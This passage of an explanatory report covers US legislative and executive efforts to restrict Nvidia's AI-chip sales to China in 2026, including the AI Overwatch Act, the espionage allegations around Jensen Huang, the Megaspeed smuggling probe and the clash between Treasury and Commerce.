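According to Eastland, Nvidia led the lobbying against the bill with the White House's support. At the Senate hearing a year later, Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. If he is right, defeating the bill cost Nvidia the equivalent of about six minutes of data-center revenue at its latest rate. Huang, who had just told the committee that the best chips should go to American companies, said he did not recall making the "detrimental" comment and did not know the details of the bill.

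Part of the bill survived in the conditions of BIS's January rule, which protect American orders and cap sales to China. Nvidia had fought the bill, but it accepted many of the same requirements as license conditions. These are less risky for the company than a law because BIS can change its own rule whenever the administration's policy changes, while only Congress can repeal a law.

### The AI Overwatch Act

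Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI Overwatch Act to give Congress a say over individual chip sales, much as it has over weapons sales. The committee approved it 42–2 in January 2026. Nvidia and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill. MS NOW describes a pressure campaign against the bill by the White House and right-wing influencers, which evidently persuaded very few committee members.

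MS NOW writes that two congressional committees would have had to approve each license. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes a weaker procedure in which the Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before granting certain licenses, and Congress could block a license by passing a joint resolution. A president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. Two other provisions in the bill's original text would have had a more immediate effect by revoking existing licenses and stopping new ones until the administration submitted a national security strategy on AI exports. The text made exceptions for trusted American companies that ship chips abroad and keep control of them, which would have suited the cloud companies.

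In July, supporters moved to add the bill to the defense package, along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, a bill on chipmaking tools. China objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Mills's report comes from a minor news site, but it is consistent with what Nvidia did a year earlier.

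In late November the provisions were still only a proposed Senate amendment, and the House had passed its defense bill without comparable ones. On 3 December, Tim Scott gave the last approval the three bills needed to enter the final package. By then the AI Overwatch Act had incorporated Banks's latest proposal, which Eastland describes as a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-caliber chips to China and other countries of concern. The act also included provisions against remote access, backed by Republican Senator Dave McCormick. It is unclear whether Mast's 30-day review survived. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package.

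The ban would not cover the H200, and Trump already says that China should not get Blackwell chips, so it would at first change little about what Nvidia can sell. Its main effect would be to stop him from allowing Blackwell sales later, which he might do. In November 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that China could have Blackwells once they were a few places behind Nvidia's best, perhaps in 12 or 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*. If the ban becomes law in December 2026, it will last until at least June 2028, more than half a year after Bessent's 24 months would end.

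Makers of chipmaking equipment did somewhat better than Nvidia. An earlier version of the Match Act would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current version lets them service those machines with American permission and gives officials time to negotiate with allies before imposing controls on foreign companies. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

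Restrictions have support in both parties. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, backs all three bills and joined Banks in demanding a security review of Nvidia's licenses for China. The Republican leaders of both chambers, Mike Johnson and John Thune, said in November that new limits were likely. Some members of Congress have had doubts. In July 2025 Senator Todd Young, a Republican who specializes in technology, worried that blocking the H20 might hand business to Chinese companies (Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025)). Republicans also have a tactical reason to act now, according to The Business Times, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and could then write the terms themselves.

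### The allegation of Chinese influence

In October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had discovered a close relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. News organizations differ widely on how certain the agencies were about her. WSVN, carrying an Associated Press story, says officials had concluded she was a Chinese spy, recruited to get Nvidia to make its best chips more available in China. Outlook India says they suspected this. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) says only that she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. The agencies have not published their evidence.

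On 8 November, Nvidia's board announced an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Jensen Huang. It said it had no reason to believe that national security or the company's secrets had been compromised. Two days later, the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz to run the inquiry. Huang resigned on 12 November, the day after new reports, unrelated to chip sales, came out about his private life. Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation, so it is unclear how much the intelligence allegation contributed.

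| Claim | Basis | Response or state of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang and did not tell the board or the government | His testimony | He admits it |
| She worked for Chinese intelligence and was meant to influence Nvidia's sales to China | Press reports about US intelligence | China denies it, he says he doesn't believe she was a spy, and no public finding exists |
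| She asked him for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China | Nvidia's general counsel, according to a lawmaker | Nvidia declined to comment |
| He shared sensitive company information with her | A question from investigators and senators | He denies it |
| Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia's chips to China | A Justice Department investigation | Megaspeed denies it, and Nvidia says it has found no proof but is still looking |
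| Nvidia knowingly sold chips to smugglers | Suspicions among lawmakers | Huang denies it, and prosecutors have not charged Nvidia |

Even if the intelligence agencies are right about Alice Huang, it would be hard to tell whether she changed anything. Jensen Huang was publicly warning against the controls by May 2023, and Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake in the Chinese market. An agent who urged him to lobby for more sales would have been asking him to do what he was already doing. The reported request for a job is the most specific sign of an attempt to gain influence. It reached the public at third hand, when Representative Gregory Meeks told reporters what Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had said in a closed session. Meeks added that Jensen Huang had not mentioned the request when lawmakers questioned him the day before.

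### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

The questions about Megaspeed are easier to investigate, since they concern company records. Huang testified that Teter put Megaspeed on the no-sale list after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). Teter listed the company in June 2025, and that November Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

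Warren accused Huang at the hearing of lying to the public and investors. Huang answered that his statements were truthful and that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed diverted chips. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he knew of government investigations into Megaspeed from some time in 2024 but could not recall when he learned of the no-sale list.

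The statement "we found no diversion" was misleading because it omitted that Nvidia had been unable to inspect some of the shipments. It may still have been literally true, since a blocked inspection does not prove that anyone diverted chips. Investigators will want to establish whether Huang knew about the blocked inspections at the time. Lawmakers said that Teter contradicted Huang on several matters, but both men spoke to the House committees behind closed doors, and the public has had to rely mostly on the lawmakers' summaries. California's attorney general subpoenaed Nvidia on 19 November to find out whether its chips or confidential information reached China and what it told investors.

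### The new committee and Huang's return

Nvidia's board created a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November. Its three members are all independent directors, chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson, and Nvidia said they would meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. The company's trade compliance and national security teams now report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily business. This could make a real difference because a compliance officer with doubts about a large customer can now take them to the committee, not only to the executive responsible for sales. But the committee may meet only four times a year, so it will learn mostly what the staff choose to tell it.

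On the same day, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the board had decided not to bring Huang back. Five days later, it voted unanimously to reinstate him. The board said it was satisfied with his candor and that information from "senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that his return posed no national security risk (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026)). Nvidia did not name the officials. Warren asked the administration to identify them and disclose what they had said, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026).

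Huang later testified that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. Trump wrote that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. The attorney general had made no formal statement, and his department was still investigating Megaspeed. The assurances may be correct, but officials gave them before the investigations were finished. The board's own inquiry also continues.

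Huang told senators that he had given $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida club. Meeks says the ballroom gift came months before the government approved H200 sales. Nobody has produced evidence that the gift led to the approval. Trump had other reasons for the policy, including the 25% payment and Huang's arguments.

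### Treasury against Commerce

The day after Huang resigned, Bessent publicly criticized the Commerce Department, which is very unusual for a fellow cabinet member. He told CNBC that the Treasury, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026)).

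An interagency committee decides by majority vote which companies to add to the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. The Trade Representative has no seat. According to Bessent, three of the five departments favored listing Megaspeed, which would be a majority if Treasury had a vote. Either the committee never voted or Commerce did not act on the result, but Bessent didn't say which.

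Fakti.bg's *The Nvidia Scandal Shakes the Trump Administration* relays a more detailed Axios report that other officials believed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had repeatedly delayed action against companies suspected of diverting chips, although Trump had approved it in May, August and November. Axios also reported that Lutnick had received a classified memo in the spring about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. The New York Times reported that he had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China. Commerce denied a direct conflict between the two secretaries, and the White House said Trump had full confidence in Lutnick. A person familiar with the Megaspeed investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened in it, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

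BIS listed Megaspeed on 23 November, the day Nvidia announced Huang's return and about six months after Trump's first reported approval. The delay has possible explanations other than favoritism. Prosecutors sometimes prefer that a suspect not learn how much the government knows, and BIS had already handed the case to the Justice Department. The administration was also avoiding new technology restrictions during its truce with China. Commerce has not publicly offered either explanation.

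Bessent was not always more hawkish than Lutnick on chip sales to China. In October 2025 Huang asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips there, and Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio were among the advisers who opposed it before Trump met Xi in Busan (Hindustan Times' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia’s Push to Export AI Chips to China*). A few days later, Bessent suggested that China might eventually buy Blackwell chips.

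Bessent also misstated the president's policy. He said Trump had made it clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100, but Trump had approved sales of the H200, which has faster memory, in December 2025. Within a week, after the remote access rule came out, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older chips needed no further restrictions (Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026)). He and Lutnick therefore agreed more about licensed sales than about Megaspeed.

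Eastland reports that Commerce issued the remote access rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. If so, Commerce, which writes the chip rules, had lost control of the most important one in years. Senators now want Lutnick to explain his part. He had reportedly agreed to testify on 10 December, but the Banking Committee has since set the date for 17 December and authorized a subpoena in case he does not come.
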